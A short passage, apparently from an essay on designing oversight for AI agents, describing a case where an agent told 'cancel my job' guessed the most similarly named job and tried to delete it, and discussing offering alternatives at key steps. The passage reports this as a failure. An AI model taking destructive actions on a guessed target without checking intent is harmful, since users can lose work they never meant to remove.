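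In the fifth case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A limit could protect other people's jobs, but it could not identify which of the user's own jobs to cancel. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that at important steps an agent should offer alternatives instead of one action to accept or reject. The agent could have listed the jobs and asked which one the user meant, so that the user could not answer with a reflexive "yes".
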